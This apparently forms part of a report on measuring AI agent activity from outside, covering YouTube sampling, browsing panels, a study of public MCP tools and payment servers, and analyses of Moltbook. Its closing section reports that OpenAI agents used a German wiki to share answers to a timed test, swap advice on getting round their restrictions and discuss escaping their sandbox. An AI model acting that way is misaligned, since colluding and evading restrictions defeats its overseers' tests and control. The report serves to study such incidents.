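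In 2025, for its twentieth anniversary, YouTube announced that people had uploaded "over 20 billion" videos, a total it had not previously disclosed. This let the researchers check their own figure. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, report that the team reran the estimate the next day and got 19.4 billion. That is close to YouTube's total, but the two numbers may not cover the same videos. The estimate excludes private and deleted videos, and YouTube did not say whether its total did.

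The slow sample also helped the researchers validate a much faster method that others had proposed in 2011. If someone searches for the first few characters of an identifier, YouTube returns up to 20 videos whose identifiers begin with those characters followed by a hyphen. Nobody outside the company knows quite why this works, and it finds only videos with a hyphen in that position. But the results closely resembled those of the slow method. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) used the faster method to collect 246,381 videos in ten samples between September 2023 and March 2024.

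### How a random sample differs from a search

The median video in the random sample had 39 views. About 4% had 10,000 or more, and the sixteen most-viewed videos accounted for over half of the sample's views. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that 72.6% had no comments. Nearly 30% of the videos that researchers watched were about video games, although uploaders had put under 13% of the full sample in the gaming category. Others were homework assignments, recorded meetings and three-second clips of ceremonies.

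A keyword search gives a skewed sample of YouTube, because the search engine favours videos that people are likely to watch. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) repeated the same searches through YouTube's official interface and got different subsets of videos on different occasions. Sometimes the interface returned nothing for a given hour, apparently because interest in the topic was low at the time. Monthly counts of search results therefore share the weakness of Google Flu Trends, since they may change with public interest even when the number of videos on a topic does not.

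Even a feed labelled "random" needs checking. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of TikTok's research interface in which more than 55% of the supposedly random videos dated from Saturdays. If people uploaded evenly through the week, the figure would be about 14%. An observatory could likewise test a company's "random" agent runs by comparing their times, customers and lengths with the totals for all runs.

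Still, a random sample of videos is a poor guide to what people watch. The research firm Omdia estimates that the least-watched 99% of videos account for only 9% of viewing time, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). A random sample of 10,000 videos would include about 100 from the 1% that accounts for the other 91%. An observatory that sampled agent products or instances with equal probability could have the same problem, since many might be abandoned experiments. To estimate how often agents cause harm, it should sample runs, or give heavily used agents a higher, known chance of selection and correct for that afterwards.

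Repeated random samples of YouTube contain different videos each time, so they can't follow a particular creator. *TubeCensus* (2026) instead follows channels through old copies of their pages in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages. It covers 106 million channels and estimates that they have 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos, or 30–36% of YouTube. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares videos counted in October 2025 with estimates of YouTube's size from 2023. By 2025 the total was around 20 billion or more, which would lower the share to about a quarter at most. The archive also captures small channels less often, so the census, like a search, over-represents popular ones.

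Researchers who sample without permission still depend on the platform. Zheng and colleagues, who maintain TubeStats, a public website with regular estimates from random samples, report that YouTube has begun to slow or block automated queries. They attribute this partly to companies that collect videos to train AI models. YouTube also changed how it delivers video, which repeatedly broke the software they use to retrieve data. By mid-2026 these changes had interrupted regular sampling, and the team was looking for workarounds. It was also preparing TokStats, a similar site for TikTok, where each sample takes months to collect.

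Outsiders could use this approach only on agents that have public addresses or post in public, as on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Most agents are like private videos, which the YouTube method can't find. Guessing the addresses of an insurer's claims agents would look like an attack on its systems, and the agents' runs have no public addresses to guess.

### A panel of volunteers

Only the platform and the user can record which posts the user was shown. Meyer, Basl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing* that researchers who can't rely on platforms should therefore ask users for this data. Their project is the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston, which has a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation.

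The observatory recruits adults in the United States, partly through online advertisements. Participants download a browser extension or a phone app, give consent, answer a survey and switch on the software. The observatory offers $10 for 30 days' use of one app, or $15 for more than one. Recruiting each participant costs about $50 on average, according to Quintana Mathé.

The consent process puts one main idea on each screen and asks seven questions about the study. People must get at least five right to join, and anyone who falls short has to answer them again. One question checks whether people understand that researchers can't guarantee their anonymity. Participants can hide some of their browsing by opening a private window, which the extension ignores. They can leave at any time, but the observatory keeps the data it has already collected.

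On computers, the extension records which pages people visit and whether they are actively using the browser. It also saves copies of pages from selected sites, including Google, YouTube and ChatGPT. These copies matter because a researcher who opens the same address later may see something else. On Android phones, the software records which apps people open and for how long.

These records let researchers compare what a platform offered with what people chose. An earlier study in *Nature* found that Google users in the US clicked on more partisan and unreliable news than Google's results showed them. The observatory's team repeated the analysis with about three times as many people and found the same pattern. This took a few weeks rather than the years the original took, because the data already existed. The team could repeat the analysis regularly to see whether Google's results were changing.

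The panel also recorded the spread of chatbots. Between January and mid-September 2024, 31.4% of active participants visited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot at least once. The same measurement covered all four and did not require usage figures from the companies.

### Who joins and who stays

The panel loses about 21% of its participants a month, according to Quintana Mathé's figures. If that rate held for everyone, only 6% of a group of recruits would remain after a year. Keeping 2,500 people active would require recruiting about 525 a month, at a monthly cost of roughly $26,000. For comparison, formal withdrawals from the UK infection survey never passed 1.4% a month. *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*, Stening's announcement of the National Science Foundation grant, mentioned tens of thousands of volunteers. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*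 lists about 10,000 participants since November 2022, with 2,000 to 3,000 currently active.

Those who join differ from the population:

| Group | Share of active participants | Share of US adults or survey benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Aged 65 or over | 7% | 22% |
| "Extremely liberal" | 13% | 5% |

Weighting could count each participant over 65 about three times, but older people who install tracking software may differ from those who refuse. Many participants are also professional survey takers. *Stress Bytes* (2025), a German study that recruited from a similar commercial panel, had to drop people who spent more than a quarter of their browsing time on survey sites. It also lost 23% of its participants between the first and last surveys.

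Browsing panels miss activity at work in particular. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked people's personal devices to study how often Americans come across AI online, and warned that it might have missed browsing on work computers. The study also recorded nothing outside web browsers. *GESIS Surf* (2026), a free system for running browsing panels, should make them cheaper to set up, but it too relies on a browser extension.

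These gaps would be severe for agents. An extension on a claims handler's computer might record the request to draft a letter, but the agent could open files and send the letter from a server without showing the handler anything. The panel would need the harness's logs instead. Some coding agents keep these logs on the user's machine, where a willing user could donate them. At the insurer, the logs belong to the company, so handlers could not donate them unless their employer agreed. The logs would also contain details of customers who did not know about the study.

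People who use agents for something embarrassing or illegal have a reason not to join the panel. Suppose 5% of users account for half the runs in which an agent does something forbidden, and none of them volunteers. If everyone uses agents equally often, the rate measured in the panel will be about half the true one. Dropout can also distort the trend, as retiring a faulty model would, if people leave the panel after a bad experience with an agent. Comparing only the people present in both months would remove the effect of changing membership, but it would miss whatever happened to those who left.

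An observatory could use even a biased panel to check a company's own figures. If 1,000 participants donated logs of 20,000 runs and agreed to let the company match them, the observatory could ask how many of those runs appeared in the company's data. If only 10,000 did, half would be missing, an omission as large as the one in Facebook's dataset, and the donated logs would show which kinds of runs were missing.

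## Public agent tools as a sampling frame: the study of 177,000 tools

Outsiders can't list the agents that companies run, but developers publish many of the tools that agents use. The dominant open standard for these tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server. The server offers separate tools for reading and creating appointments, and describes each tool in words the agent's model can use. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use the calendar.

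Tools limit what an agent can do. Without them, an agent can draft a letter but can't send it. A list of published tools therefore gives some idea of what agents could be doing, and download counts suggest which tools are popular. The list can also give early notice of new capabilities. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude app and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

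The list can't show how many agents exist, because one server may supply thousands of agents or none, and some agents don't use MCP. The AI Agent Index website reports that 20 of the 30 products it covers support MCP. Support is more common among products that automate business workflows (12 of 13) than among the rest (eight of 17).

### From 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers

Merlin Stein of UK AISI built such a list for *How are AI agents used?*, published in March 2026. Most of the servers in the final dataset, 16,956, came from a GitHub search for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). Another 2,437 came from Smithery, a registry about ten times the size of the official one. Stein also consulted two well-known lists of servers, but every server kept from them had already turned up on GitHub or Smithery. The searches therefore probably missed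 few prominent servers, though they may have missed many obscure ones.

These sources produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject entries that were not servers. A server also had to describe its tools clearly in its readme, the introductory page of a software project. This left 19,388 servers, or 26% of the candidates. The model extracted 177,436 tools from their readmes, about nine per server.

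Each rule could exclude working tools. A good server with a thin readme would fail the readme rule, and a new server has had less time to get a star. The rules could also admit tools that don't work, since a readme shows only what the developer says the software can do.

A later collection shows how much the rules matter. Cohere's *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026) describes 123,069 servers and 696,291 tools that the AI company gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. That is more than six times as many servers as Stein had, partly because there were more servers by then and partly because the sources and rules differed. Cohere's collection contains 85% of the servers in MCPZoo, the largest earlier collection. If the two were independent samples, Cohere would have about 85% of all public servers, and the total would be about 145,000. But collections that draw on the same directories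 overlap more than independent ones, so the total is probably higher.

### How reliably the model sorted the tools

Stein had the same model classify each tool by its direct impact and its generality. The direct impact could be perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing or planning) or action (changing something outside the agent). A tool could be narrow, like one that only sends one cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, like one that controls a web browser. The model also matched each tool to one of the 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. That was too many tasks for the model to consider at once, so it first chose one of 12 broad fields, then a cluster of tasks within that field, and finally a task.

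Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact of a tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| Task field of a tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Task field of a server | 78% | 0.32 |
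| Generality of a server | 72% | 0.3 |

The generality label is less reliable than its 72% agreement rate suggests. The model labeled about 21% of the servers general-purpose. Two people who each gave that label to a random 21% of servers would agree 67% of the time, because both would usually choose "narrow". Stein considered the labels for specific O*NET tasks even less reliable and based the main results on the 12 broad fields.

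Random labelling errors can make a change look smaller than it is, so imperfect labels don't necessarily create a false trend. Suppose the model recognised 81% of action tools and correctly rejected 81% of the others. Under the correction formula used for disease tests, a measured rise from 27% to 65% would then correspond to a true rise from 13% to 74%.

But labeling errors average out only over many servers, and downloads are concentrated in a few. On npm, a site that distributes JavaScript software, 13 servers accounted for 79% of the downloads in the study. They averaged about 6% each, so mislabeling one could move the general-purpose share of npm downloads by about six percentage points. By comparison, the general-purpose share across the whole study rose by only nine points, from 41% to 50%. An observatory could reduce this risk with little effort by checking the most popular servers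 by hand.

### What the tools are for

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools but 5% of downloads. Cohere also found that computing made up most of the tools it could match to an occupation, so this result does not depend on Stein's smaller list.

Cohere, however, used a much stricter definition of a match. It counted a tool only if it could carry out a whole O*NET task, and just 2.6% qualified. A tool that fetches a customer's address might count as customer service under Stein's definition but not under Cohere's. An observatory that reported the share of tools "for" an occupation would have to specify which definition it used.

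The largest change was the shift toward action tools, which rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the growth. An observer can learn less from these tools than from narrow ones, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or to submit an insurance claim.

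AI systems also helped write a growing share of new tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein searched the first 30 days of each project's history for signs such as a line crediting Claude Code as a co-author. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no such line. A commercial AI-text detector flagged the readmes of 85 of the 197 projects Stein ran it on, and the search of project histories had caught only 24 of those 85. The measured shares are therefore probably too low. The measured rise may be too steep, though, because developers who switched from chatbots to coding agents that sign their work would have increased the measured share without using AI on any more projects.

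Stein compared the tools with six sets of usage data from AI companies. These are the shares related to computing and mathematical occupations:

| Data | What the share measures | Computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Comet, a browser agent, 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Usage | 36.6% |
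| Claude through its API, November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 2025 | Tokens (pieces of text) | 58.0% |
| Public MCP tools, 2024–26 | Tools | 65.8% |
| Public MCP tools, 2024–26 | Downloads | 92.0% |

The figures come from different periods and methods. Bing Copilot's figure is low partly because its researchers spread general activities such as writing over many occupations. Still, the figure for Comet, which can act on websites for its users, is far below the one for MCP downloads. People who install software packages are mostly developers, so the 92% is probably higher than programming's share of all agent work.

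### Why a download is not a run

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (20%) to download counts from npm or the Python Package Index (PyPI), a similar site for the programming language Python. The matched servers were not a random sample, because they had to be packages that people install on their own machines. Only PyPI had country data. The map of action tools relies on 528 servers, which is 5% of the servers with action tools and under 3% of the full list.

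The paper gives two shares for China, 5% and 11%. The 5% is a share of downloads of servers with action tools, according to the map's caption and UK AISI's summary, although the paper's introduction calls it a share of all tool usage. The 11% covers every type of tool, according to a note to the comparison of usage studies. Both could be correct, but if action tools made up 65% of PyPI downloads, China's share of the rest would have to be about 22% to bring its overall share to 11%. The paper does not explain such a large gap between China's share of action-tool downloads and its share of the rest.

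The 5% figure for China therefore holds for action tools, but the 11% figure needs checking. The paper also gives the US share as both about half and 57%, and gives two totals for the downloads behind the map, 11.91 million and 6.73 million. Neither figure for China measures its share of agent use, because PyPI's users are mostly Western.

A download records an installation. If one of the insurer's programmers installs a server once and uses it for 1,000 runs, the count rises by one. If a colleague's coding agent reinstalls the server on a fresh virtual machine for each of 1,000 runs, the count rises by 1,000. Some companies also keep their own copies of packages, and installations from those copies aren't counted. Monthly downloads in the study grew from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, but this doesn't show how much the number of runs grew.

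Stein also had to estimate tool use from server downloads, and assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Suppose people download two servers 1,000 times each. One has two tools for reading a database, and the other has 18 for clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser. Action tools would get 90% of the estimated use, even though the two servers are equally popular. Part of the measured shift towards action could therefore come from browser servers that divide their work into many small tools.

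Tools that run on a supplier's computers need no download, and neither do ready-made connections in apps such as Claude. This part of the market is large. *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, from Microsoft, mentions that the automation company Zapier advertises 30,000 tools, equal to about a sixth of Stein's list. If developers switch from installing a server to using a hosted version, downloads fall while use stays the same.

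Companies also build servers for their own systems and never publish them. Cohere suspects that these private servers do more of the back-office work that its collection lacks. The insurer's tool for sending claims letters would be one example. Suppose private and hosted tools account for half of all use, and software makes up 40% of that half and 90% of the half that downloads capture. The true software share would then be 65%.

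Stein tested for this bias with Smithery's usage counts, which include some hosted servers. The paper's text says IT tools made up about 80% of use on Smithery, though a detailed table gives 65% or 75%. All three figures are below the 90% for downloads. But Smithery's servers are also public, so the comparison can't show what happens inside companies.

### One reading per server

The study has a 16-month panel of monthly downloads but only one description of each server's tools. Stein read the readmes of older servers on 1 October 2025 and those of servers created since then on 1 February 2026.

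Suppose a server could only read email when it appeared in December 2024, and its developer added a tool for sending email in August 2025. Stein's dataset would treat the server as able to send email from December 2024. If the developer added the tool in November 2025 instead, the dataset would never include that tool. The rise in action tools therefore reflects people downloading different servers and leaves out most of the change within servers. The dataset also omits servers that their owners deleted before the readings, even from the early months when those servers were available.

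An observatory could fix much of this without waiting years for new data. GitHub normally keeps every earlier version of a readme, and Stein used project histories to date the first signs of AI assistance. The observatory could extract each project's readme from the end of each month and classify each version. Deleted projects would still be missing, so it would also have to start saving its own copies.

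### Two lists of agent products

A list of products is closer to a list of agents than a list of tools is, but someone has to decide which products to include. For the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, from 2025, Staufer and colleagues used a language model to search for candidates and compared the results with other lists. A product had to act with little oversight and meet at least one of three criteria for importance. It could attract 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, its developer could be worth at least $1 billion, or the developer could belong to certain industry groups or have signed certain safety commitments. A little-known start-up's agent could therefore become eligible if Microsoft bought the company.

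The Index records 45 pieces of information on each of 30 products, but it relies on what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the rest and received substantive comments on only four products.

The first edition covered 67 systems, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Staufer and colleagues later tightened the criteria to study fewer products in more depth, so the fall to 30 does not mean the market shrank. To compare editions, they would have needed to apply the old criteria to the new candidates too.

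*AgentPulse* finds candidates by scanning OpenRouter's catalogue and GitHub's trending projects every six hours. A product qualifies if outside developers can use it, it is mainly for tasks with several steps, and it has at least one of the 18 signals, such as benchmark scores, package downloads or social media mentions. The 50 entries include toolkits for building agents, such as LangGraph, and an entry called "Claude MCP", which appears to be the Model Context Protocol itself.

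AgentPulse gave OpenAI's Codex an adoption score of zero because it is a closed product, although Codex had the second-highest score on a coding benchmark among the 11 agents with published results. The adoption score is not a count of users, so a zero does not mean that nobody used Codex.

Adding products to a sample can change a finding even if the existing products stay the same. When AgentPulse covered 36 agents, the more widely adopted ones attracted slightly more favourable comments. After its developers added 14 more, the relationship reversed, with a correlation of −0.29. They attribute this to several popular additions with mixed reviews. An observatory that adds products every month should therefore also publish separate results for its original products.

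None of these lists would help find the insurer's 10,000 claims agents. If the agents' supplier sold a well-known product, the Index and AgentPulse might both include it, but only as one entry. Stein's list would include the agents' public tools but not the insurer's private ones. A sampling frame of deployments would have to come from suppliers, operators or several sources combined.

### The trial with UK financial authorities

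The tool study was part of a trial monitoring project between UK AISI and the UK's financial authorities, including the Bank of England. Regulators were concerned that agents might make risky payments, such as cryptocurrency transfers, at scale, with little oversight or chance of reversal. Stein had the model grade each server's control over payments from 0 to 4. A server got 1 if it only displayed past payments, 2 if it created a payment request, 3 if it paid through a company such as PayPal, and 4 if it could transfer cryptocurrency directly.

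Servers that could execute payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Human raters agreed with the model on 83% of the payment grades (kappa 0.42), so the exact numbers are uncertain. Payment servers seem to have multiplied about as fast as public tools in general (about 34-fold, compared with 36-fold), so the increase does not show that developers were turning towards payments in particular. It is still relevant to a regulator worried about the total amount of risky activity.

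The main advantage was speed. A server for the wallet of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. According to Stein, Coinbase's website did not announce a wallet for agents until the middle of the year, and surveys of financial firms had not yet picked up such wallets. Stein recommends using tool counts to decide which firms to interview and which usage records to request. The paper reports no regulatory decision that relied on the counts, so the trial shows that the monitoring is feasible but does not yet show that it is useful.

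The Bank has since become more concerned about agents. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that its existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. The Bank also surveys financial firms directly, and *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) is its fourth such survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Surveys take longer than scanning GitHub, but regulators can require firms to describe systems they have not made public.

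Payments may also become harder to monitor through MCP. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes separate protocols for agents at online checkouts, such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol. An agent could also type a card number into an ordinary shop's website, and the only public sign might be a download of a browser tool months earlier. Stein proposes measuring agents' share of all financial transactions, which would provide the denominator that tool counts lack. Banks and payment companies would need a way to identify payments made by agents.

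## Agents observed from outside: Moltbook and the German wiki

Some agents write in public, so outsiders can sometimes see what agents did as well as what their tools let them do. Moltbook, a social network that opened to agents in January 2026, soon held hundreds of thousands of their posts. In September, researchers reported thousands more on an old German wiki where nobody had expected agents. An observatory could collect posts from both sites without asking an AI company, but it would struggle to work out who was behind them and how many it had missed.

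### Accounts and active agents on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, started Moltbook as a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*. Humans can read it. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, a harness that can operate its owner's computer and browser. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates the launch to 28 January 2026, while *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 27 January.

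Li reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. Jiang and colleagues found only 12,684 agents that had created a post or a community by the end of January, about 8% of 150,000. Their count leaves out agents that only commented or voted, so the share that did anything was probably higher.

Registrations soon became useless as a measure. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz discovered that the site had left its database open and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all the agents. Anyone could register thousands of agents with a simple script. The news site 404 Media found that the open database also let humans post as any agent, so a post did not prove that an agent had written it.

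A public archive of Moltbook shows how an observatory could follow such a site. Its software repeatedly queries Moltbook's API for new posts, comments and profiles and adds them to a database, along with regular snapshots of the site's totals. Because it collects posts as they appear, it keeps those that are later deleted. Jiang and colleagues instead worked backwards from newer posts to older ones, which misses anything already deleted. The archive can still miss a post that appears and is deleted between two queries, and it would stop growing if Moltbook closed the API, as Twitter did.

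By 14 April 2026 the archive held about 2.6 million posts from 175,886 agents. The site was still running eleven weeks after its launch, but fewer than 12% of the 1.5 million agents claimed in its first days had ever posted. Li reports that 75.4% of the agents originally classed as autonomous disappeared entirely from a longer dataset covering fourteen days. Attrition was lower in the American browsing panel.

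*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) represents Moltbook data as a network that changes over time. The dataset covers 30 days and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It records the lifetime of every link, such as one agent's comment on another's post, so researchers can look for groups of agents that work together to promote the same posts.

Of the coordinated episodes identified, 98.33% lasted less than a day. An observatory that checked for coordination once a day would catch only about a quarter of six-hour episodes. Posts with coordinated support received about six times as much early interaction as similar posts without it, though the coordinating agents' own comments and votes may account for part of the difference.

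A few accounts can also dominate the totals. In an earlier version of the same paper, Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, nearly all on 5 February. Jiang and colleagues describe a burst of 4,535 near-identical posts from one agent, about a tenth of everything they collected. Averages per post or per comment give such accounts a lot of weight, so an observatory should also publish results per agent and, where it can link agents to owners, per owner.

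### Timing as a test of autonomy

Even a complete archive would not show whether an agent chose to post or its owner told it to. Li tried to infer this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, check Moltbook and decide whether to post. Their owners can also tell them to post at any time. Li therefore expected agents acting alone to post at regular intervals, and agents under human direction to post irregularly.

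The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and treated those in between as ambiguous. Here are two invented accounts with five posts each:

| Account | Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Li's class |
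|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Autonomous |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

Both accounts post every four hours on average. But B's owner might have ordered four posts in one evening and a fifth the next morning.

Li released two versions of the analysis five days apart, and the results changed a good deal:

| | 7 February 2026 | 12 February 2026 |
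|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to the longer period and to ignoring the timing of comments, which agents often write in reaction to something. The later figures cover only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data, because the other 82% had posted too little to classify.

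The supporting evidence changed too. In the first version, 28.5% of the most irregular accounts belonged to Twitter users with no followers, against 18.3% of the most regular, and irregular accounts were more likely to post promotional material. Li took this as confirmation, since people who manipulate a site tend to use throwaway accounts. In the second version, neither the owner's profile nor the content had a statistically significant relationship with timing. Li's explanation is that the three measures capture different aspects of human involvement. Another possible explanation is that timing is a poor guide to human involvement.

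Li's main remaining evidence came from a 44-hour shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and when it returned on 3 February, every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-directed agents came back first, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention.

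Two problems weaken this comparison. The second version still uses the 36.9%, although its own figure for all classified accounts is 54.8%. The shutdown may also have distorted the test. If the 44 hours count as one interval, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight would have a coefficient of variation just over 1, and the test would label it human-influenced. Accounts that posted both before the shutdown and straight after it would all have such a gap, so unless the calculation leaves it out, many of the early returners would look irregular whoever was directing them.

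Uninterrupted agents can also look irregular because they don't post every time they wake. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each check-in, independently, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its check-ins scores 0.71, which is ambiguous. To score below 0.5, it must post at more than three quarters of them. The test therefore favours agents that always have something to post, which may well be the least thoughtful ones.

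*Autoreflection* (2026) lists other innocent causes of irregular posting, including replies to a mention, retries after the site refuses a request, and a laptop being shut down. It treats regular posting as potentially decisive evidence of automation, but irregular posting as much weaker evidence of a human.

The busiest accounts support that view. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of its data. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, by a stricter threshold of 0.7, but their median intervals between actions were under four minutes. The most active agent performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a human to have typed them, although a human may well have written the script.

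Regular posting does not prove autonomy either, because an owner can have an agent post advertisements on a schedule, as Li acknowledges. The 15.3% is best understood as the share of classified accounts that posted on a steady schedule. Nobody knows how many agents on Moltbook chose what to post. A log written by the harness could settle this for each post by recording whether a timer or a person started the run.

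### What the test did to the viral claims

The question mattered because Moltbook became famous for posts that seemed to show AI agents thinking for themselves. Agents discussed their consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. For each of six such themes, Li looked for the earliest post containing its keywords and checked the timing of that account's posts.

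In the first version, the posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an ambiguous account with a coefficient of 0.88. The accounts that first mentioned a secret language and "my human" had posted too little to classify. Li traced "my human" to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today". In the second version, Li attributed four of the six themes to accounts with signs of human involvement, one to the platform's instructions and one to an account with mixed signs.

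Li emphasises that none of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous by this test, so six chosen at random would have a 37% chance of including no autonomous accounts (0.847⁶). The result is consistent with viral themes starting on the same sorts of account as everything else. The first account to use a keyword may also have had little to do with how the theme spread.

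Tracing individual posts gave better evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.14% afterwards. This is consistent with a few people having prompted them, though those people's agents may simply not have reconnected.

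Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* made a similar point early on. There were too many comments, arriving too fast, for humans to have written them all, but any particularly interesting post might have started with a human. If humans wrote only 1% of posts, but readers were 100 times as likely to share those as the rest, about half the posts shared on other sites would be by humans. Screenshots are therefore a much worse guide to what agents post than a random sample of the archive.

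### The posts on DseWiki

Everyone on Moltbook is supposed to be an agent, but most website owners don't expect agents to post on their sites. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The disclosure prompted Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and their colleagues to search the internet for other agents. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit.

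*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researchers asked the language model Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of older websites that agents might have used, then looked into each kind. One suggestion was early wikis, whose pages visitors can edit. In late August, this led the researchers to DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

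Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had turned the German wiki into a message board. OpenAI had apparently given them a timed test that involved looking up information online, and they used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. The agents were not meant to post anything on the internet.

According to the timeline in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, the agents first posted on DseWiki on 24 May. Willison reports that a moderator noticed the pages and cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week. On 21 June the site received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The agents stopped the next day, apart from a last burst of activity on 1 and 2 July.

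A site with about two edits a year is easy to monitor, and the moderator noticed something wrong after nine days. But the activity looked like spam, and the moderator had no obvious place to report it. Outside researchers found the posts twelve weeks later. An observatory could shorten that delay at little expense by giving the owners of small websites somewhere to report odd activity.

Published counts of the posts differ. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, gives more than 15,000 edits. ictbusiness.biz's *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki, and collusion.wiki gives about 18,000 posts in all. These counts may be consistent, since the agents used several sites and "more than 15,000" includes 17,000. The true total is probably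 higher, because DseWiki does not guarantee to keep edits of 64 characters or fewer and some deleted pages cannot be recovered.

The number of agents is even less certain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the messages carried 3,700 different names, all chosen by the agents. This isn't a reliable count of agents, because an instance could have used several names or shared a name with other instances.

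### Evidence of who ran the agents

About half the agents chose names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could choose such a name, so the names alone prove little. Roughly 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The tasks resembled the tests that AI developers set their models. The posts stopped a day after visits from OpenAI's addresses began, which is stronger evidence of a link. On 26 June, days after most of the activity had ended, 33 OpenAI addresses visited the site.

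Together these made a strong circumstantial case, and OpenAI largely settled the matter by acknowledging the incident after the report was published. Before publication, it had told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when.

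Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

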